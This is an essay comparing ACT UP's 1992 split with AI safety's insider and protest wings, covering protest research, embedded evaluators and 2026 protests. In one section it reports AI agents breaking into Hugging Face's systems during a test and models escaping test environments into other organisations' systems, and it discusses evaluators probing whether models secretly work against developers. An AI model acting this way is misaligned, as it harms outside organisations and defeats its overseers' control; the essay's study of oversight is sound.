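If the insiders needed protesters, the split could have hurt them by weakening ACT UP. Schulman thinks the split marked the beginning of the group's decline. Walsh and Harrington say the trouble started earlier. They write that by 1992 activists were exhausted, infighting was common, and many of ACT UP's leaders and members were dead or falling ill. Harrington has an interest in this version because it makes TAG look like a result of the decline instead of its cause. But the proposal to stop meeting officials had already divided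 the group at the end of 1990, so he is right that serious conflict came before the split.

The timing of each possible cause limits what it can explain:

| Possible cause | When it began | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Infighting | By the end of 1990 | Decline before and after the split, and the split itself |
| Deaths and exhaustion | From the start; AIDS deaths did not fall until 1996 | A steady loss of experienced members |
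| The split | January 1992 | A faster decline from 1992 |
| Clinton's election | November 1992 | Decline from 1993 |
| Effective drug combinations | 1996 | Why ACT UP did not recover |

Between a dozen and twenty people left ACT UP in the split, a small number for a group whose meetings had drawn up to 900 at their peak. But they included the people who knew most about drug trials, as well as Staley, who had chaired the fundraising committee. Money mattered a great deal to the members who stayed. In Commons Social Change Library's *Commons Conversations* (2023), Schulman recalled that an art auction raised $650,000, and that women with AIDS who needed to travel to a hearing could ask the fundraisers to pay. The Latino Caucus got money the same way to start a chapter in Puerto Rico. The women and people of colour who had criticised the treatment activists therefore stood to lose the most if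 ACT UP became poorer.

Clinton's victory probably made protest harder to organise, because ACT UP had spent years attacking President Bush and the new president signed a reform of AIDS research within five months of taking office. The new drugs of 1996 removed much of the remaining urgency in rich countries, where they cut the AIDS death rate by two-thirds, according to Walsh and Harrington. Schulman's history covers 1987 to 1993, so it ends before those drugs arrived.

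The split probably sped up a decline that deaths and infighting had already begun. Monthly attendance figures for 1991 and 1992 would help separate these causes, but Staley's figure of 900 covers only the peak. Schulman writes that "we don't know" whether ACT UP, if it had healed, could have contributed to a broader movement for universal health care.

### San Francisco and Philadelphia

The San Francisco chapter of ACT UP split in 1990, more than a year before New York's. Brenda Lein and Matt Sharp founded ACT UP/Golden Gate that September. The immediate dispute was over how to make decisions. The new group concentrated on treatment and access to it, while ACT UP/San Francisco worked on broader social issues. The two groups sometimes cooperated until 1994.

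By the late 1990s, ACT UP/San Francisco had allied itself with people who denied that HIV causes AIDS and blamed patients' illness on the drugs. ACT UP/Golden Gate changed its name to Survive AIDS in 2000 to avoid being confused with the other group. It said that members of ACT UP/San Francisco had stalked and physically attacked AIDS activists who disagreed with them.

The treatment experts' departure may have made this easier, since they were best able to answer bad arguments about HIV. But the denial came years after the split, and Survive AIDS blamed it on people who had gradually taken over the chapter and driven out long-standing members. New York's chapter also lost its leading treatment experts, but it did not turn to denial. A group that anyone can join and vote in can be taken over whether or not it has split.

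San Francisco's treatment activists also made different choices from New York's. They kept the ACT UP name for ten years, and in 1994 they opposed TAG's attempt to delay saquinavir. Activists could evidently leave a larger group to work on treatment without adopting TAG's caution about new drugs.

ACT UP/Philadelphia kept protesting and took up access to treatment in poorer countries, where the emergency continued because most people with HIV could not get the drugs of 1996. Philadelphia's survival shows that a chapter could survive both the deaths of the early 1990s and the arrival of the new drugs if it found a cause for which protest was still needed.

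Three chapters cannot show whether splits are harmful in general. They worked in different cities with different members, and people remember them partly because something unusual happened to them. More than 70 chapters formed, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many split and how long each one lasted. The three cases do rule out the claims that a protest group always collapses after its treatment experts leave and that it always carries on as before.

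### What each wing achieved after 1992

ACT UP's clearest success after the split was the wider definition of AIDS. It also helped Haitian refugees with HIV whom the US government was holding at Guantánamo Bay. Schulman told the Commons Social Change Library that the Housing Committee found them places to live so that they could leave. This partly answers the criticism that ACT UP's organisers had ignored the Haitians' march across the Brooklyn Bridge. Both campaigns helped people whom TAG's research work would not have reached quickly.

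ACT UP members also proposed a rival plan for research, the McClintock Project, named after the geneticist Barbara McClintock. It would have brought scientists together in a single, centrally directed effort to cure AIDS. TAG's plan left the research with the NIH's existing institutes and gave one office more power over their AIDS budgets. Congress adopted TAG's plan and never created the McClintock Project.

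TAG's proposal was much easier to pass because it fitted into a bill that Congress was already considering, while a new research programme would have needed its own money and staff. This does not show that TAG's plan was scientifically better. A central project could have made immunologists and virologists work together, which TAG also wanted. But such a project works best when scientists know roughly what they are trying to build, and in 1992 they did not know how HIV destroyed the immune system. There is still no cure that most patients could use, so the results so far offer little support for either plan.

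TAG's dealings with Roche are the best evidence against the claim that insiders get nothing without protesters behind them. According to Harrington, TAG got Roche to double the size of one of its main saquinavir trials in 1994 and 1995, while members of ACT UP campaigned on the other side. Nobody was threatening to demonstrate for larger trials. Roche did have reason to take TAG seriously, since TAG had protested against it over ddC in 1992 and the FDA was also worried about the evidence for saquinavir. But by then TAG's influence came mainly from its members' knowledge and their ability to persuade people.

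TAG's members did not give up protest for good either. In 2000 they ran workshops in South Africa with the Treatment Action Campaign, a local activist group, to teach people about HIV drugs. Walsh and Harrington write that police arrested Harrington in 2012 at a march on the White House during an international AIDS conference. In the police van he met Charles King, the head of Housing Works, a New York organisation that houses people with HIV. They came up with a plan to end the epidemic in New York, an insider project that grew out of their meeting at a protest. The state and city governments later endorsed it.

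### Experiments on radical and moderate groups

Researchers call the effect of a movement's radical groups on its moderate ones the "radical flank effect". It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do. Historical cases are poor evidence of which is more common. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning support, which would make it look as though the radicals had helped.

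Simpson and his colleagues avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. In one, participants read about two animal rights groups. Some, chosen at random, read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The rest read that it blocked traffic, poured animals' blood over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of the second group, which was peaceful. The other experiment used a similar design with climate groups.

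In both experiments, people who had read about one group's radical tactics gave more support to a second, peaceful group. The increase was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). It came from the first group's tactics, since support for the second group did not change significantly when the first had a radical goal but peaceful tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the peaceful group gained.

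Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have favoured a positive result, because people read about one group immediately after the other. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) also found a positive effect, this time outside the laboratory. In its survey of 1,415 people, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil, a disruptive British climate group, became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate one. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard about Just Stop Oil, so something else may have caused both changes.

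Other experiments have not consistently found this benefit. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. According to Faunalytics' summary, *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, the radicals lost support, and the moderates' gain was not statistically significant in the second experiment. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, with a representative sample of 8,001 French people, found no gain for a moderate climate group.

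An Austrian experiment suggests one reason for the disagreement. *They're going too far* tested 1,407 people and found that a radical group increased support for a moderate one when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, but not when they endorsed them. This fits Staley's view that Congress welcomed TAG more once it had lost its image as a group of troublemakers. A member of ACT UP could not have distanced himself from it so easily.

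Researchers also disagree about whether disruption harms the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on American movements in which extreme tactics reduced support because people identified less with the protesters. In the French experiment, participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less they supported climate policies such as a carbon tax.

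Most of the newest studies find that people turn against the protesters but not their demands. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) gave 1,698 people in Germany a news report about a climate protest in Berlin. On an 11-point scale, people rated the protesters' actions at 8.0 when they stayed in a park and 5.9 when they blocked the street. Support for the demands was about the same in both cases, and feelings about other climate activists did not change. The volunteers leaned left and were mostly men, but the pattern was similar in underrepresented groups. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two more German experiments, in which blockades and attacks on art also reduced sympathy for the movement, especially on the left, without changing support for its policies.

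Disruption may even draw attention to a problem. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments on 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Both groups thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building than of activists who held a rally. But in the British experiment, reading about the blockade made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act.

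These studies mostly measure what people say just after reading a short text. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) instead let 1,907 people in Britain give a climate charity money they had just earned. Those who read a negative news report gave slightly less than those who read a neutral one, but the difference could have been chance. Radical tactics were linked to lower donations only indirectly, among people who read neutral reports and found the tactics less acceptable or effective.

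The French result deserves more weight than a typical single study because its sample was large. If its groups were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, compared with fewer than 600 in Joly's experiment. Disruption may slightly reduce support for a policy, an effect that smaller studies miss. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, concludes that radical groups can help or hurt moderate ones, and that harm is more likely when the radical groups use violence.

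These results are hard to apply to ACT UP, because its negotiators mainly needed to persuade a few officials and executives, who knew them far better than a survey participant knows a group in a news report. In December 1989, about 7,000 people protested at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York, and one of them threw a communion wafer on the ground. The protest outraged the public and divided ACT UP. If officials had reacted the same way, the treatment activists would probably have lost influence in 1990, but they were winning votes on the ACTG's committees that year.

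Fauci, at least, could separate the activists' arguments he agreed with from protests he disliked. *How ACT UP Changed America* (2021), an article by a reporter who was in the audience, describes the last day of the San Francisco AIDS conference in June 1990. Fauci told researchers not to dismiss activists just for lacking scientific training, and received a standing ovation. An hour later, hundreds of protesters threw condoms at the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, and made so much noise that the reporter could not remember a word of his speech.

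## The insider and protest wings of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, particularly by acting in ways their developers did not intend and cannot control. Many people in the field worry most about superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly every mental task, because they think it could kill everyone.

They disagree about how to prevent this. The insider wing consists of safety staff at AI companies, outside evaluators whom the companies allow to test their systems, and policy advisers. The protest wing marches, pickets and occasionally goes on hunger strike to pressure companies and governments to slow down or stop. Until about 2023, the field consisted mostly of insiders, according to Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

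### What the insider wing can point to

Insiders have had their clearest successes in government. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, credits their approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Those parts include requirements for "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The British government's AI Security Institute hired researchers from leading companies to test those companies' models, and other countries set up similar institutes. President Trump has since revoked Biden's order, and the EU has delayed parts of its Act.

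Safety researchers at AI companies have persuaded their employers to devote a lot of computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Critics worry that this is "safetywashing", which gives a company a reputation for caution while it builds more powerful models as fast as before.

Outside evaluators have gained access more recently. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, might act against the companies using them.

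### The promise to embed evaluators

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had not intended the break-in. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. An outsider who tests a finished model learns only how it behaves in the test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that an embedded evaluator could follow a model through its development and investigate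 the decisions behind its behaviour.

Evaluators quickly set out what they thought such a promise required. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, appeared on 18 September. The signers wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, to tell the public how much access they had been given, and to have no other significant business with the company they were assessing.

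Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet the last condition. Accenture had been running a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic is also paying directly for Accenture's work.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is much stronger. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

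Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

It is not yet clear how narrow the redactions will be. On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that the study found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

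Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks. The study shows that a company can have a respectable safety reason to keep evidence from the public. McCandlish also said that the study had begun well before the promise to embed evaluators and was separate from it, so it is not evidence of how the new terms will work.

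OpenAI took longer and has promised less. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
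| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

None of the four has the access of an ordinary employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to its staff. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

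Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships. But it had already given people a reason to doubt this in October, when it fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI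 disputed their account. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Mowshowitz (2026) is fairer in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks OpenAI chose good partners and may well have satisfied the White House Accord, in which AI companies voluntarily agreed in September to work with independent auditors. But he does not think it has kept Altman's promise. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise for one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a more limited programme.

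### The protesters' demands and numbers

PauseAI, which has branches in Britain and the United States, wants companies to stop developing more powerful models. It forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI also campaigns against superintelligence. Stop the AI Race, a newer group, organised several of the protests outside company offices in San Francisco in 2026.

Michaël Trazzi, who founded Stop the AI Race, first tried a hunger strike. He was one of a handful of people in the San Francisco area, Britain and India who went on hunger strike in 2025, and he spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had been frustrated by a short PauseAI protest and decided that the way to pressure a company was "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". The strikers addressed the companies, whereas hunger strikers in the climate movement have usually addressed governments.

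The first protests of 2026 did the same. In February, people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). In March, protesters outside Anthropic wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company agreed to one, a demand that Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls hedged. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) covers a July march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic and then Google DeepMind.

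In the autumn, protesters asked more of governments. On 17 September they marched to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that they also wanted a global treaty and urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. Torrez (2026) covered the same protest for a local television station in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report based on the news agency AFP, describes a rally in November before a meeting between President Trump and President Xi of China. The rally's organisers wanted the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence.

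Irreplaceable, a different kind of organisation, joined them in October. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had founded it in August to press Congress to regulate AI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable organised rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. One placard outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a concern that has little to do with superintelligence.

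The individual protests have been small:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | More than 300 | Anews |
| March | San Francisco | Between a few dozen and about 200 | Transformer |
| July | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 14 November | San Francisco | About 150 | Enikos |
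| 21 November | London | Hundreds | Anews |

Turnout in San Francisco did not grow steadily, even though the attack on Hugging Face had put AI safety in the news. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, has suggested that people who really understand the issue tend not to like protesting. But figures for single cities leave out part of the movement, since Irreplaceable held rallies across the country in October and Stop the AI Race announced rallies in about 20 cities for November.

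Protesters can point to fewer results than insiders. No leading company has agreed to stop building more powerful models. Press accounts link the September promises to the attack on Hugging Face and to researchers who left Anthropic and voiced their fears in public. Protests may have added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence of how much.

### Violence and threats

The protest groups have had to answer for people they do not control. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by someone described as a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

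On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in the middle of the night. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a list of AI executives' names and home addresses, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

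Many people outside the field were less troubled, and some joked on social media about paying the suspect's bail. Transformer argues that the attack shows the danger of warning people about extinction without giving them a political movement to join. A movement might offer angry people something better to do, and the article points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect. But the suspect had already found PauseAI's forum, which evidently did not give him enough of an alternative.

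Insider organisations have dealt with violent language too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired the video producer John Sherman to run its public engagement. Just over two weeks later, clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. The organisation parted ways with him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

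### What each wing thinks is wrong with the other

Protesters think insiders trust AI companies too much. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, said the climate movement had taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". He complained that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as the good guys, when all the companies are in "the same race to the bottom".

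Some insiders share this worry. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, imagined learning that people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. He said anyone who heard this might think something was going wrong.

Those who want a mass movement also argue that expert advice cannot compete with money. Leading the Future, an alliance of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million to help politicians who favour the industry. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks Congress will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out". Sherman, more bluntly, described the insiders as "stuck".

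The commentator Anton Leicht makes the most developed case against the protest wing. He thinks AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. It might be "captured by reductive overtones" and would expose serious organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". To draw a crowd, the movement would also have to take up other people's complaints about AI, and preventing extinction might drop out of its demands.

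Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, is similarly concerned about allies with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation". His example was the dispute over how much water data centres use. At Irreplaceable's rally, placards mentioned data centres and water as well as the pause, which suggests that he and Leicht correctly predicted what a broader movement would look like.

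A broader movement would not necessarily be worse at preventing extinction. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. If politicians respond to what voters care about, they may ignore campaigners who talk only about extinction. Leicht's approach avoids diluting the message, but it depends on officials continuing to listen to experts, and Trump's revocation of Biden's order showed how quickly that can change.

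The insider wing can also reply that it finds out things protesters could not discover from the street, such as how much faster Anthropic's research had become. Two weeks after METR's study, protesters outside Anthropic's offices carried signs saying "Ban RSI", according to Africanews' *US* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. The protesters had worried about this before, but METR had given them some independent evidence.

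### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Protesters have a strong example of why voluntary promises are not enough. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models, but it removed that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had made the change to avoid slowing its development.

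The argument for this change is that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on, because they would build the dangerous systems anyway and the paused company would have less influence over how they did it. If Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, its pause could make the outcome worse.

Many protesters accept part of this reasoning. In March they asked companies to pause only if all the others did too. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who was at the November rally, said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and if only the United States did, China would. He concluded that only a treaty could work, whereas Anthropic concluded that it should keep developing AI in the meantime.

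The history of the pledge still supports the protesters' view of voluntary commitments. Anthropic made the promise by itself and withdrew it by itself when keeping it threatened to be expensive. It could end its agreement with METR in the same way. How the company applies the rules it has kept is also in question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

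Companies sometimes slow down without being forced to. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned run of one type of training on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* stressed that smaller runs were continuing and that the hold was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". A hold like this may prevent a particular accident, but it is far from what PauseAI wants.

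### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of their own industry. They belong to the insider wing if it is defined by where people work, but that wing usually makes its case in private. They also did not quit when protesters asked them to in September.

More than three times as many people signed the letter as joined the February march in London. Signing takes less effort than marching, but it can be riskier for someone whose employer will read the letter. It may also have more influence, because a company can ignore strangers outside its offices more easily than researchers it would struggle to replace.

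Amodei gave his September essay a very similar title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The letter may have influenced him, or the phrase may just have been in common use already. CNBC's account mentions the researchers who had left his company. That would also be pressure from employees, though from people who had given up their jobs.

Employees who stay have more to lose by speaking out. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he was right, some of the people best placed to warn the public had become less willing to do so just as OpenAI was preparing to let evaluators in.

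## Where the comparison with AI safety holds and where it fails

A search found no writers who compare AI safety with ACT UP or TAG, but it was not exhaustive. People in AI safety more often look to other movements. Transformer quotes Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, on the campaign against slavery. He finds it hopeful because abolitionists quickly changed the public's mind about something "deeply embedded in the economy". But the law banning the slave trade came twenty years after they founded their committee in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades longer. That pace would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

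UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) instead likens Stop AI's civil disobedience to that of the British climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes from the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors that self-policing by technical experts is never enough.

Campaigners outside AI cite ACT UP but disagree about its lessons. Gonsalves (2023), in *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, objects to groups that invoke its legacy to argue for further deregulation of the FDA. Gonsalves helped found TAG, which in 1994 wanted the FDA to ask for more evidence. Someone who knew only about the 1988 FDA protest might well conclude that the agency should ask for less.

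None of these works compares the 1992 split with AI safety, so the comparison below is original analysis. How far the lessons of the split apply to AI safety depends on what each movement wants from the institutions it deals with, what it can withhold from them, whom it speaks for, where its insiders came from, and how soon anyone can tell who was right.

### Whether both wings want the institution to succeed

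Both wings of AIDS activism wanted the FDA and the NIH to do their jobs better. ACT UP wanted a shorter wait for drugs, but in 1988 it said it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", according to WETA. The Women's Caucus fought NIAID to get more research on women. So when Harrington persuaded researchers to improve a trial, his opponents in ACT UP could benefit too.

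The two wings of AI safety have less in common than ACT UP's did. Members of ACT UP objected to particular drug trials, but hardly any of them objected to testing drugs at all. In AI safety, insiders mostly want companies to build powerful AI safely, while Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than humans. To someone who wants a ban, an insider who makes a model safe enough to release may have helped the company do the wrong thing.

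Many AI protesters want something less than a ban. Like the protesters in March, the people at the July march in San Francisco asked each company to pause only if all the others did. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes joining because of this demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. A company's employees could support the demand without wanting the company to fail, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the pace of development in July. On this point, the AIDS comparison works fairly well for protesters who want a conditional pause and badly for those who want a permanent ban.

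The movements also differ in what they gain from delay. AIDS activists who blocked a trial would have postponed the drugs they needed. AI protesters want delay, so a protest that delayed a new model by three months would be a small success even if it persuaded nobody. Disruption could be more useful to them than it was to ACT UP, but there is no sign that their protests have delayed a model.

### What each movement can withhold

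AIDS researchers could not finish a trial unless patients joined it and followed its rules, so they had a reason to listen to activists. Epstein writes that activists still needed conventional political pressure at some points.

AI protesters have no comparable leverage over AI companies, which can train a model without their cooperation, whereas the ACTG could not run its trials without people with AIDS. Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. Of these, workers are the most like trial patients, because a company would struggle to replace its best researchers. But a company can dismiss an employee who causes trouble, as OpenAI dismissed three in October, and an employee who resigns may go to a competitor and do the same work there.

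Protesters might gain leverage by winning over voters. PauseAI argues that policymakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A member of the European Parliament told the group that they agreed with it but could not act without public support. PauseAI told this story while asking for donations, but it is a plausible account of how politicians think. If protesters could deliver votes, politicians would need them much as researchers needed patients, but marches of a few hundred people do not show that protesters can do this.

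Evaluators have leverage because they can withhold their approval, and a company that has promised independent scrutiny needs someone respected to provide it. However, a company can look for another evaluator, and Anthropic's first choice was a consulting firm that already did business with it. Evaluators would have more leverage if they acted together. For example, the organisations behind September's open letter on embedded evaluation could refuse any post that did not meet the letter's conditions, which would be the nearest thing in AI safety to a boycott of a drug trial.

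### Whom the members can claim to represent

AIDS activists spoke for patients, although most of ACT UP's members did not have HIV. Science for the People's *Geographies of Care* argues that people of colour, poor people, transgender people and people who injected drugs remained underrepresented even when activists set up research groups to take back power over treatment. It adds that drug companies and the government used many of the groups' findings, which transferred that power to the state. The first criticism is fair, but the second is less convincing because patients needed companies to make the drugs and the FDA to approve them.

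The sociologist Gould (2019) thinks it unrealistic to expect a mostly white organisation in a racist society to be free of racism, but she doesn't accept this as a reason to refuse to learn anything positive from ACT UP. This seems right, since a group can represent some patients badly and still find out how to change a drug trial.

Although their membership had gaps, AIDS activists had an identifiable constituency, because a blood test showed who had HIV. Activists with HIV could describe the illness and the trials from experience, which gave researchers information they needed.

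If superintelligence could kill everyone, AI safety activists are speaking for the whole world, including people who have never heard of them or think they are wrong. Nobody has experienced the danger they fear most. The people whom AI has already harmed mostly have other concerns. An article from the research organisation Social Change Lab (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) gives the example of Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The article describes such causes as scattered, local and not yet joined into a movement.

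Other people with direct experience include women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. According to Transformer, they are among the people least represented in AI safety, and the protesters outside Anthropic in March were mostly men and nearly all white. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, complained that people in the field could not design solutions for those they did not listen to.

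Both wings can more reasonably claim public support for regulation. Transformer reports that in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But those people might be satisfied with outside evaluators or might want a pause, so the survey doesn't show which wing they support.

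### Where the insiders came from

Most of TAG's founders came to AIDS research as outsiders and gained entry by protesting and learning the science. Epstein shows how they won credibility without the usual qualifications. They also changed researchers' standards for credibility, so that knowing what patients would tolerate came to count as a kind of expertise.

AI safety's insiders were mostly professionals from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Their money created a supply of trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The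 article argues for more advocacy, and the imbalance supports its case, but the Inquirer's account is consistent with it.

Some of ACT UP's protesters became experts and then left, whereas in AI safety the experts came first and most of the protest groups appeared after 2022. AI safety has no equivalent of the January 1992 split, because its experts and protesters never belonged to one organisation. Some of the experts have since moved towards protest. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, spoke at the March protest in San Francisco.

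Safety researchers' backgrounds also make it harder to tell whether AI companies have co-opted them. TAG's members had stated their aims in public before they joined any committee, so Epstein could compare what they wanted before and after. A safety researcher who went straight from university to an AI company may have no such record. If that researcher now thinks the company should keep building more powerful models, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the job changed their mind.

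Transformer describes a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named mistakes the field was making. One of their main complaints was that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders find it hard to trust the field's stated motives when these so often lead to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking".

### How soon results could settle the argument

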